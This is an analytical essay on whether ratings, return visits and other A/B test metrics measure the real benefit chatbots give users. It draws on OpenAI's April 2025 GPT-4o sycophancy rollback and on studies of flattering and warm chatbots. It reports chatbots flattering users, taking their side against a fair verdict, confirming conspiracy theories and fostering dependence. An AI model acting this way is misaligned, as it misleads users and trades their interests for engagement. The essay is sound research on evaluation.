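Return visits are harder to fake than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and they can be measured for every user in the test, including those who never rate anything. Returning also takes some time, so it is a better sign of how much users value the product. Bing's reliance on sessions per user makes sense for a search engine, because people have questions to look up anyway and can easily take them to a competitor.

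Chatbots don't always meet those conditions. Employees who have to use the assistant their employer bought would return to a bad version nearly as often as to a good one. Users may have no reason to return if one visit solved their problem, and may come back because they got a wrong answer and need to sort it out. A companion chatbot can also create part of the need it meets. Good evidence that return visits measure search quality therefore doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

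At Google, developers who expressed more positive sentiment in one four-week period were more likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in later use. This is not strong evidence against using return visits as a measure, because errors in the sentiment scores probably weakened the relationship, and people also stop using a tool for reasons other than disliking its answers, such as changing jobs or finishing a project. It does show why Nam and colleagues call retention a lagging signal that does not explain why users leave.

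### Accepted output

Coding tools can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and keeps it. This measures usefulness better than time spent does, because the programmer has judged the text good enough to put in a file. The data come only from people who leave suggestions switched on, and totals give the most weight to those who accept the most text. The measure is of little use for chat assistants, where users often take an idea from a reply without formally accepting anything.

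A version can raise its acceptance rate, the share of its suggestions that users accept, by offering only easy ones. Suppose model A makes 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30, each of which saves 10 seconds. Reading and dismissing each of the other 70 takes 2 seconds, so the net saving is 160 seconds. Model B makes 50 suggestions, all obvious, and the programmer accepts 25, each of which saves 4 seconds. Reading and dismissing the other 25 takes 50 seconds in total, so the net saving is 50 seconds. B has the higher acceptance rate, 50% against 30%, but A saves more than three times as much time.

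Microsoft stops counting retained characters for Copilot after five minutes, so the count doesn't reflect an afternoon spent fixing a bug a month later. Accepted output is therefore decent evidence that a suggestion was usable, but much weaker evidence of productivity.

### When the metric rises and the benefit falls

A small model shows how a sound experiment can favour the worse version. Suppose a company's metric depends on the benefit that users get and on agreeableness, meaning how much the chatbot flatters them and takes their side:

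change in metric = 0.5 × change in benefit + 0.4 × change in agreeableness

The new version lowers benefit by 2 points and raises agreeableness by 5. The metric rises by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.4 × 5 = 1 point.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 50, a test with 10,000 users per arm gives a standard error of 0.71. A typical 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.4 to 2.4, and the company might hesitate to release the new version. With a million users per arm, the interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.14. The company is then practically certain that the metric rose, and it will release a version that leaves users worse off. The test estimated the effect on the metric correctly, but the company mistook it for an effect on how much users benefit.

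A tester can't detect the mistake from the result alone, because a rise of 1 point would also follow if benefit had risen by 2 and agreeableness had stayed the same, or if benefit had stayed the same and agreeableness had risen by 2.5. A second metric helps only if it gives benefit and agreeableness different relative weights. If ratings and return visits give them the same relative weights, a match between the two metrics adds no information about benefit. Jacobs and Wallach warn of the false security such matches can give in software that predicts reoffending, where scores built on arrest records will tend to agree with each other.

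This imaginary metric meets the causal definition of validity, since greater benefit does raise it. It could also be a good guide on average. Suppose that, across many candidate versions, changes in benefit and agreeableness are independent, follow bell curves around zero and vary equally. Then about 21% of the versions that raise the metric will lower benefit. If agreeableness varies five times as much as benefit, the figure is 42%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The risk of choosing a less beneficial version therefore depends partly on which of the two developers can change more easily, and making a model more agreeable may well be easier than making it more useful.

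Whether agreeableness contaminates the result depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company that wants to know how pleasant people find the chatbot could reasonably count the 5-point rise as part of the answer.

### Should anyone overrule the users?

One could reply that users know their own lives. Economists infer what people value from what they choose, which they call revealed preference, and it is somewhat presumptuous for a company or researcher to declare that people who keep returning to a product gain nothing from it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval of conversations in which they hand over their judgement could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

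Outside judges also make mistakes. About one in three of Microsoft's tests succeeded. This is good evidence that product teams predict user behaviour badly, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what benefits users, because a useful change could fail to move a poor metric. Replacing human judges with a language model does not remove the doubt, because *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions the validity of its judgements too.

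Cronbach and Meehl point out that the standard used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. A psychological test that contradicts this rating may be right. They also describe how people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and then found it so much more consistent that nobody now checks it by touch. A behavioural metric could likewise turn out to be better than the judgment of the experts who first vetted it.

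Users' choices are good evidence of a system's value when users can judge what they are getting, suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves and have a real alternative. A reader choosing between two styles of bedtime story doesn't need an expert to correct the choice. A programmer who uses an assistant for six months, runs the code it writes and then pays for another year gives better evidence of its value than most outside reviewers could.

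A thumbs up for medical advice is much weaker evidence when the user cannot tell whether the advice is right. An ordinary A/B test also doesn't show people choosing between the versions, since each user sees only one. Bing's users typed more queries when they got bad results because those results made more work for them. They never saw the good results, so the extra queries don't show that they preferred the bad ones.

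## Do ratings and return visits track users' interests?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of ChatGPT within days of its release, even though users had seemed to like it in an A/B test. The company withdrew it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the version got through the company's checks.

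### How the update reached ChatGPT's users

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff tried many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model.

In the last part of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

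The new model did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts without live users. OpenAI then A/B tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such tests the company looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. Some of the expert staff who try out each new model by hand felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI writes that they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the staff's vague unease.

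The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail.

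*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, includes some details that the company has not published. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The article gives no figures for either effect.

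The reporters also write, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, apparently before the release. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged the problem. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than a vague unease.

### What the A/B test missed

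The test may well have measured users' preferences correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH after its release, but vocal users are not a random sample, and OpenAI has published nothing suggesting that the average user came to dislike it. By then, people could also compare absurd examples online, which a user in a small test had little chance to do. The test failed because none of its metrics measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged.

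Thumbs ratings were also a poor check on this model because OpenAI had used them to train it. Training that rewards thumbs-up ratings should produce a model that gets more of them, whether by being more helpful or more flattering. Either way, an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will then show an improvement.

The A/B test may have missed part of the problem by comparing two sycophantic models. After the rollback, ChatGPT ran on GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. GG was probably also the control arm, since it was the version in use when the test ran. If so, the test could show only which of the two models was more sycophantic.

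A small test would have missed rare harms even with a good metric. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if software could recognise those signs without error, the sample-size rule given earlier would require about 34,000 users per arm to detect a doubling of the rate, and about 2.4 million to detect a 10% relative increase.

The episode does not show that A/B tests generally mislead. It concerns one update, which became famous because it went wrong, and OpenAI has not published how often other updates that won its A/B tests turned out well. The offline evaluations also missed the fault.

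### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI gave two explanations, and they call for different remedies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account of 2 May, it stressed that it lacked a measure of sycophancy. A longer test with the same metrics would eventually reveal the flattery if people tire of it. But if they go on enjoying flattery that is bad for them, the company has to measure the flattery itself, because a longer test would be just as misleading.

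OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It said it would improve its A/B tests, but did not say which metrics it would add or drop.

Return rates remained important to the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the attention to return visits by saying that people come back to something useful. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report of October 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting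 ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. A company can adopt that goal for its model's behaviour without changing what its A/B tests count.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

Controlled experiments can test directly whether users reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

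They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were with the sycophantic replies, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

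| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

This experiment is close to an A/B test of two model versions. A company that judged the versions by rated quality or by intention to return would release the sycophantic one, and about 400 users per arm would be enough for the result to look convincing. Participants gave little sign of noticing the sycophancy, and many who had talked to the sycophantic model described it as objective, fair or honest.

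The disapproving version was harsh, however. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the instructions for the live chat. Whatever the user had done, one version had to treat it as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may therefore have preferred support to condemnation, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to a fair assessment. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

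Some people who apologised less may not have been worse off. The imagined disputes had an outside verdict, though it came from an internet forum. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. Finally, people said they would return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

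Friendliness, like flattery, can please users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They added a pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, at varying strengths. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked as if they were building a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

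On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The warm versions' lead on engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. But people who had talked to warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6.0 points over the month, and this gap widened slightly from week to week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in some addictions.

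The warm versions did not measurably affect people's wellbeing. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the warm and cold versions (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health didn't differ significantly either. A company would have been wrong to take the higher ratings as a sign that users' mental health had improved, but this trial gives no reason to take them as a sign of harm.

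Over the month, liking and wanting usually moved in the same direction, with both rising for 45.2% of participants and both falling for 18.1%. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. But people's answers fluctuate from week to week, so some would show this pattern by chance. Wanting rose for about 68% of all participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of people would show the pattern, which is more than the 23% observed. Warmth did make the pattern more common. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

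Warmth did not noticeably affect ratings of helpfulness. Participants found the warm versions only 0.22 points more helpful, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. They also preferred moderate warmth to the highest setting. Asking people whether a reply helped them may therefore keep a model's friendliness from skewing a test. It would probably not prevent skew from a model that takes their side, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated such replies as better.

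The trial compares versions directly but bears only indirectly on return visits, because the researchers set how often participants came back. The nearest measure was participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future, which was 5.8 points higher after a month with the warm versions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) likewise reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. Both results fit the earlier point that a companion chatbot can create part of the need it meets.

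More use may also harm users in ways that no metric inside the product records. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people in person. Some participants wrote that they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

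This experiment compares using AI with not using it, so it can't show that a version with a higher return rate makes people lonelier than its predecessor does. In an earlier month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this may be because lonely people used the chatbot more. Zhao and colleagues' random assignment rules out that explanation for their own result and weakens it for the earlier one, although the effect they found is modest and participants knew which group they were in.

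### Ratings when users regret what they did

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

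The above-average approval of risky conversations mentioned earlier comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval varied with the type of harm. It was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and then felt that the action wasn't really theirs. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it at once and came back to say so. Approval was also low where users had adopted value judgements that did not reflect their own values, but it was above average where they had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed.

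Ratings thus seem to track users' interests only when users find out that something has gone wrong. This fits with people ordinarily using a thumbs-down to complain.

The study bears only indirectly on A/B tests because it does not compare versions. The risky and ordinary conversations involved different people and different subjects, and users chose whether to leave a rating. The same users might have approved of a more careful reply just as much. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on this.

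### Programmers' sense of their own speed

With coding tools, researchers can compare users' impressions with measured working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026), the AI research organisation that ran the trial, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later report on a survey, METR (2026) says the programmers overestimated the speedup from AI by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

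A company that asks users how much time an assistant saves them may therefore hear that it saves time when it actually slows them down. This is less of a problem for an A/B test of two assistants, because both groups have an assistant, whereas the trial compared AI with no AI. If people overestimate their speed by 40 points with either version, the error cancels out. It distorts the result only if one version makes work feel quicker or easier without saving more time. That seems quite possible, for example if one version writes long stretches of code that the programmer then has to correct, but the trial did not test it.

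METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, they took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

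Refusing to give up a tool is a strong form of returning to it. METR thinks programmers probably did work faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, so their attachment to it may have reflected a real benefit. But the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the experiment, and it could not settle whether the benefit was real.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found another gap, between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for tasks that it makes easier, such as building an interactive dashboard they would otherwise have done without. Such tasks raise an assistant's usage figures as much as important ones do.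 The value estimates may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions, and concluded that the two whose public work it could check had both overstated their gains.

### Can A/B tests favour retention by accident?

After the GPT-4o episode, some of the discussion raised a broader worry that A/B tests could gradually make chatbots better at keeping users than at helping them, even if nobody at the company intends it. A change to a language model usually has side effects. An update meant to improve the model's mathematics may also make it a little more flattering, or a little less willing to admit ignorance. If the company releases only the updates that keep return rates up, side effects that bring people back will survive more often than those that drive them away, as in natural selection.

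Suppose a company A/B tests 100 updates, of which 50 happen to make the chatbot slightly more flattering and 50 slightly less. If flattery raises return rates, perhaps 60% of the more flattering updates pass and 40% of the less flattering ones. The company then releases 30 updates that increase flattery and 20 that reduce it, a net drift of 10 updates towards flattery that no one asked for.

The argument depends on four conditions. Return rates, or a closely related measure, must decide which updates are released. The unhelpful trait must raise those rates within the length of the test. Later versions must inherit the trait, which is likely if each model builds on the previous one or on its users' conversations, and less likely if the company trains a new model from scratch. Finally, the trait must not be removed by some other check. In the example, an evaluation that rejected one in three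 of the more flattering updates would leave 20 steps in each direction and stop the drift.

Helpfulness also brings people back, so selecting updates by return visits favours helpful ones too. The concern remains because making a model more agreeable may be easier than making it more useful.

Any single test exerts only weak pressure on a model, since the decision to release or reject an update carries just one bit of information. Training on users' ratings exerts much more, because it adjusts the model after many individual answers. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy mainly to its training, and the A/B test then failed to stop it. The choice of HH from a handful of candidates would fit the argument about selection, but a single choice doesn't establish a trend.

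Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer that scored highest on a reward model like Meta's, but trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection didn't change the share of harmful answers much. Selection by approval therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot worse, at least when the score takes account of honesty and harmlessness, which a return rate doesn't do directly.

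## Do results from a week or two hold for months?

Meta tested each version of its chatbot for 7 days, and Microsoft tested Copilot's models for 5 to 14 days. But the participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop all agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, and that running every test for that long isn't feasible. Companies usually measure the effect in a short test and extrapolate. This works if the effect stays about the same or changes in a way the company can predict.

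### Why effects change

Users react to the fact that something has changed, as well as to the change itself. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, that replaced a button for the website Outlook.com with one for the company's mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. But the increase in clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, tried the one next to it too, and stopped once they understood what had happened. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users.

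An initial reaction that wears off is a novelty effect. The opposite, when use grows as people get to know a new feature, is a primacy effect. A company can estimate either by checking how the gap between the arms changes. If T₁ and C₁ are the treatment and control averages in the first week, and T₂ and C₂ those in the second, then

change due to learning = (T₂ − C₂) − (T₁ − C₁)

If the treatment arm leads by 0.30 clicks per user in the first week and 0.10 in the second, the estimate is that learning has removed 0.20. This estimate is wrong if something else, such as a holiday, changes the effect between the two weeks. An older design avoids this problem by keeping a third group on the old version for the first week and then switching it to the new one. In the second week, this group and the original treatment group both use the new version and differ only in how long they have used it. This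 design needs more users and is more complicated to set up.

A short test can exaggerate one effect of a version and miss another. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the warm chatbots' lead on engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. A company that had asked users only after the first conversation would have overestimated the later lead almost threefold. It would also have missed the growing desire for AI companionship. After a month of daily conversations, users of the warm versions wanted AI companionship more than users of the cold ones, by 5.8 points. In a parallel study, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once, and a month later the difference was 1.3 points and not significant.

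Habits also take time to change. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 15% of it is present on day 7 and 28% on day 14. Detecting an effect 15% as large takes about 45 times as many users, so a week without a significant difference is weak evidence that a version won't change people's habits. Subscriptions cause a similar delay. A one-week test of a chatbot with monthly billing covers the renewal date of fewer than a quarter of subscribers, and when it arrives, they have had the new version for only half a week on average.

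Finally, dissatisfied users may leave. Suppose a new version drives away 100 of the 1,000 users assigned to it, and the other 900 behave as before. The average per active user doesn't change, but total use falls by 10%. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, simulated this problem for a streaming service that shows advertisements between streams. They took real click data on 41,768 users and added an early rise in clicks that faded and a higher rate of departure. In the first week, the average gain in clicks was 0.32. The estimated long-term effect per active user was close to zero (0.02), but the total clicks expected from a user before leaving fell by 0.70. Because the researchers built in the departures, the simulation shows how an analysis can miss them but not how often this happens.

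### Predicting the later effect

A surrogate is a short-term metric used to predict an effect on a long-term outcome. The simplest is an early measurement of the same outcome, such as days of use in the first week to predict days of use over six months. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate, and their participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better surrogate.

A surrogate index combines several short-term metrics, and often some user characteristics, into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Analysts first use past data to estimate the average long-term outcome for users with given metrics and characteristics. They then apply the resulting formula to everyone in the new test and compare the average predictions in the two arms. For example, if past users averaged five more active days over six months for each extra active day in their first week, a version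 that adds 0.06 active days per user in the test week has a predicted long-term effect of 0.3 active days per user.

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable, but inferring long-term results from short-term ones requires two further assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. The first, surrogacy, is that once analysts know a user's short-term metrics and characteristics, knowing which version the user had does not improve their prediction of the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a product breaks this assumption, because it keeps affecting users after the test. For example, one version of a coding assistant might write code that is harder to maintain. Programmers could accept as much of its code in the first week as they would from the other version, then lose hours to maintaining it in the third month, and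 no first-week metric would show this.

The second assumption, comparability, is that the relation found in past data still holds in the new test. One workshop participant described how a team can break it. Suppose users active on day 7 have usually still been active on day 60, and the team tries to raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. More people now open the app on day 7, but many come because of the notification, and there is little reason to expect them to stay as long as those who came unprompted.

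Past data can also mislead because people differ in unrecorded ways. Someone with a lot of free time may use an app heavily this week and still use it next year, which makes early use look like a stronger cause of later use than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that predictions then overstate long-term effects, and that a version can even raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In a 21-month advertising test at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

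These predictions often have misleadingly narrow confidence intervals. A formula gives similar predictions for similar users, but their actual behaviour will vary much more, so the predicted outcome has a smaller variance than the real one. The interval also doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are false.

A surrogate index can still work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates were, after the first month, indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers using only one to six months of revenue data did not detectably improve on the existing approach.

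### How often the verdict changes

Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants did not think it was a common problem for an early gain to become a later loss, or vice versa. They also thought such reversals were overrepresented in the public literature because they make more interesting stories. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft likewise wrote that they could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. That criterion is strict, since a modest reversal may never reach significance.

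The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, with a total of 1,098 arms. They used data from each user's first 14 days to predict the user's average over 63 days. They report that the prediction would have led Netflix to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

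This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant difference" would have been right 79% of the time. Some agreement was also inevitable because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the 14-day predictions were not significant, 7.5 percentage points more than for the 63-day results, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

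Of the arms that Netflix would have released based on the 14-day prediction, 79% also showed a significant improvement over 63 days, and none proved significantly harmful. But deciding at 14 days would have missed 35% of the arms that were significantly better over 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are probably still the better choice. A company could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests, and would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the improvements it missed. The argument holds if the company has enough good ideas left to test and extra tests cost little.

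Effects change in size more often than in direction. At Pinterest, badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A change in size can matter as much as a reversal when a new version costs more to run, because a 7% gain might justify the cost when a 2.5% gain doesn't. Selection may explain some of the shrinkage that companies observe. If they follow up only versions with an impressive first week, the winner's curse will make later weeks look worse even when the true effect is constant.

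### When early results pointed the wrong way

Some of the known reversals come from holdouts, in which a company keeps a group of users on an old version, or without a feature, for months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two reversals, and Sigerson and colleagues add the one on notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
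|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking of posts for a random group of users | After 1 month, activity was higher on most metrics, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | After 2 years, overall activity was lower |
| Facebook filtered notifications to show only relevant ones | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group |

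In Facebook's first test, most of the effect came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements. A one-month test would have suggested that penalising them reduced activity. All three cases involve material that gets attention immediately but may leave people less inclined to return. Similarly, when Bing deliberately degraded its search results, users first searched more and then gradually came back less. Sigerson and colleagues' participants said reversals are more likely with changes to content quality, games that charge players too aggressively, and pricing tests distorted by how far ahead customers book.

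The evidence for these cases is thin. The sources include internal Facebook documents, a book, and a quotation from someone at YouTube, and the published summaries give neither confidence intervals nor the size of the later effects. Even so, the cases show that the 63 days of the Netflix comparison would have been too short to establish what happened on Facebook after a year or two.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Long tests are expensive, so companies reserve them for their most important changes. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effect is very large in either direction, especially when the new version is obviously bad. Microsoft's mail-button test, for example, could not have produced a long-term result. The participants' view that reversals are rare therefore rests on a selected set of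 tests, which provides more information about versions that looked good than about those that looked bad.

### Users whom a short test misses

Short tests also include too many heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users make up two-thirds of the test but only half of the site's users.

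This can reverse a result. If a new version helps each heavy user by 1 point and harms each light user by 1.5 points, the one-day test shows an average gain of 0.17 points, although the average across all users is a loss of 0.25.

With visitors this frequent, a week would almost eliminate the problem. But many products have users who appear much less often. A one-week test will include only about 21% of the people who open a chatbot on one day in 30, and a two-week test will include about 38%. Wang and colleagues show that when a product has many such users, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the length of the test in days, so doubling the length only halves the bias.

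The same relation suggests a correction. If h(k) is the estimate from k days and h(k − 1) the estimate from one day fewer, then

corrected estimate = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

removes the part of the bias that is proportional to 1/k. Wang and colleagues reduce the noise by leaving out each day in turn and averaging the shorter estimates. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one too low by 0.002. When they added a novelty effect, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013.

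However, the correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. This may be reasonable for a small change to a web page, but it clearly fails when the test is meant to find out whether a better chatbot brings people back more often, as in Meta's tests. Estimating the effect on people who never open the product during the test, or who join later, requires further assumptions about how they resemble the people who took part.

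### What carries over to AI systems

Nearly all this evidence comes from feeds, search, streaming and advertising. Sigerson and colleagues mention that chatbots may face a similar problem when a company adjusts the model or its instructions, but none of their public examples involves a chatbot. The general view that reversals are rare may be less reassuring for chatbots, because a new language model changes the quality of the content itself, and participants considered reversals more likely with that kind of change. A version that agrees with everyone, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, may resemble clickbait, but it isn't known whether users eventually tire of it.

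The tasks people use AI systems for also change. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week test of a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks on its own. People might use it for routine debugging during the test, then start moving whole programs from one language or platform to another after the release.

If the mix of tasks changes after the test but the effect on each kind of task stays the same, reweighting the effects by the new mix can correct the result. Suppose 90% of the tasks in the test are debugging, where the new version raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, and 10% are writing documentation, where it raises the rate by 6. The average gain is 2.4 points. If documentation later grows to half of all tasks, the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 points.

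Reweighting can't help with tasks that were absent from the test. If 30% of later tasks are migrations and the other 70% are split equally between debugging and documentation, the overall effect is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × effect on migrations

If the new version lowers the success rate on migrations by 10 points, the total is −0.2, so the release has made the agent slightly worse. A test with a million users would give very precise estimates for debugging and documentation, but the effect on migrations would remain unknown.

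The task can also affect how users' opinions change over time. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics with their chatbot. The personal conversations started 2.6 points ahead on engagement, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, and there was no significant difference over the whole month. Their helpfulness ratings fell even faster relative to those of the political conversations. If users gradually start using a chatbot for different things, the company can't expect early ratings to stay valid.

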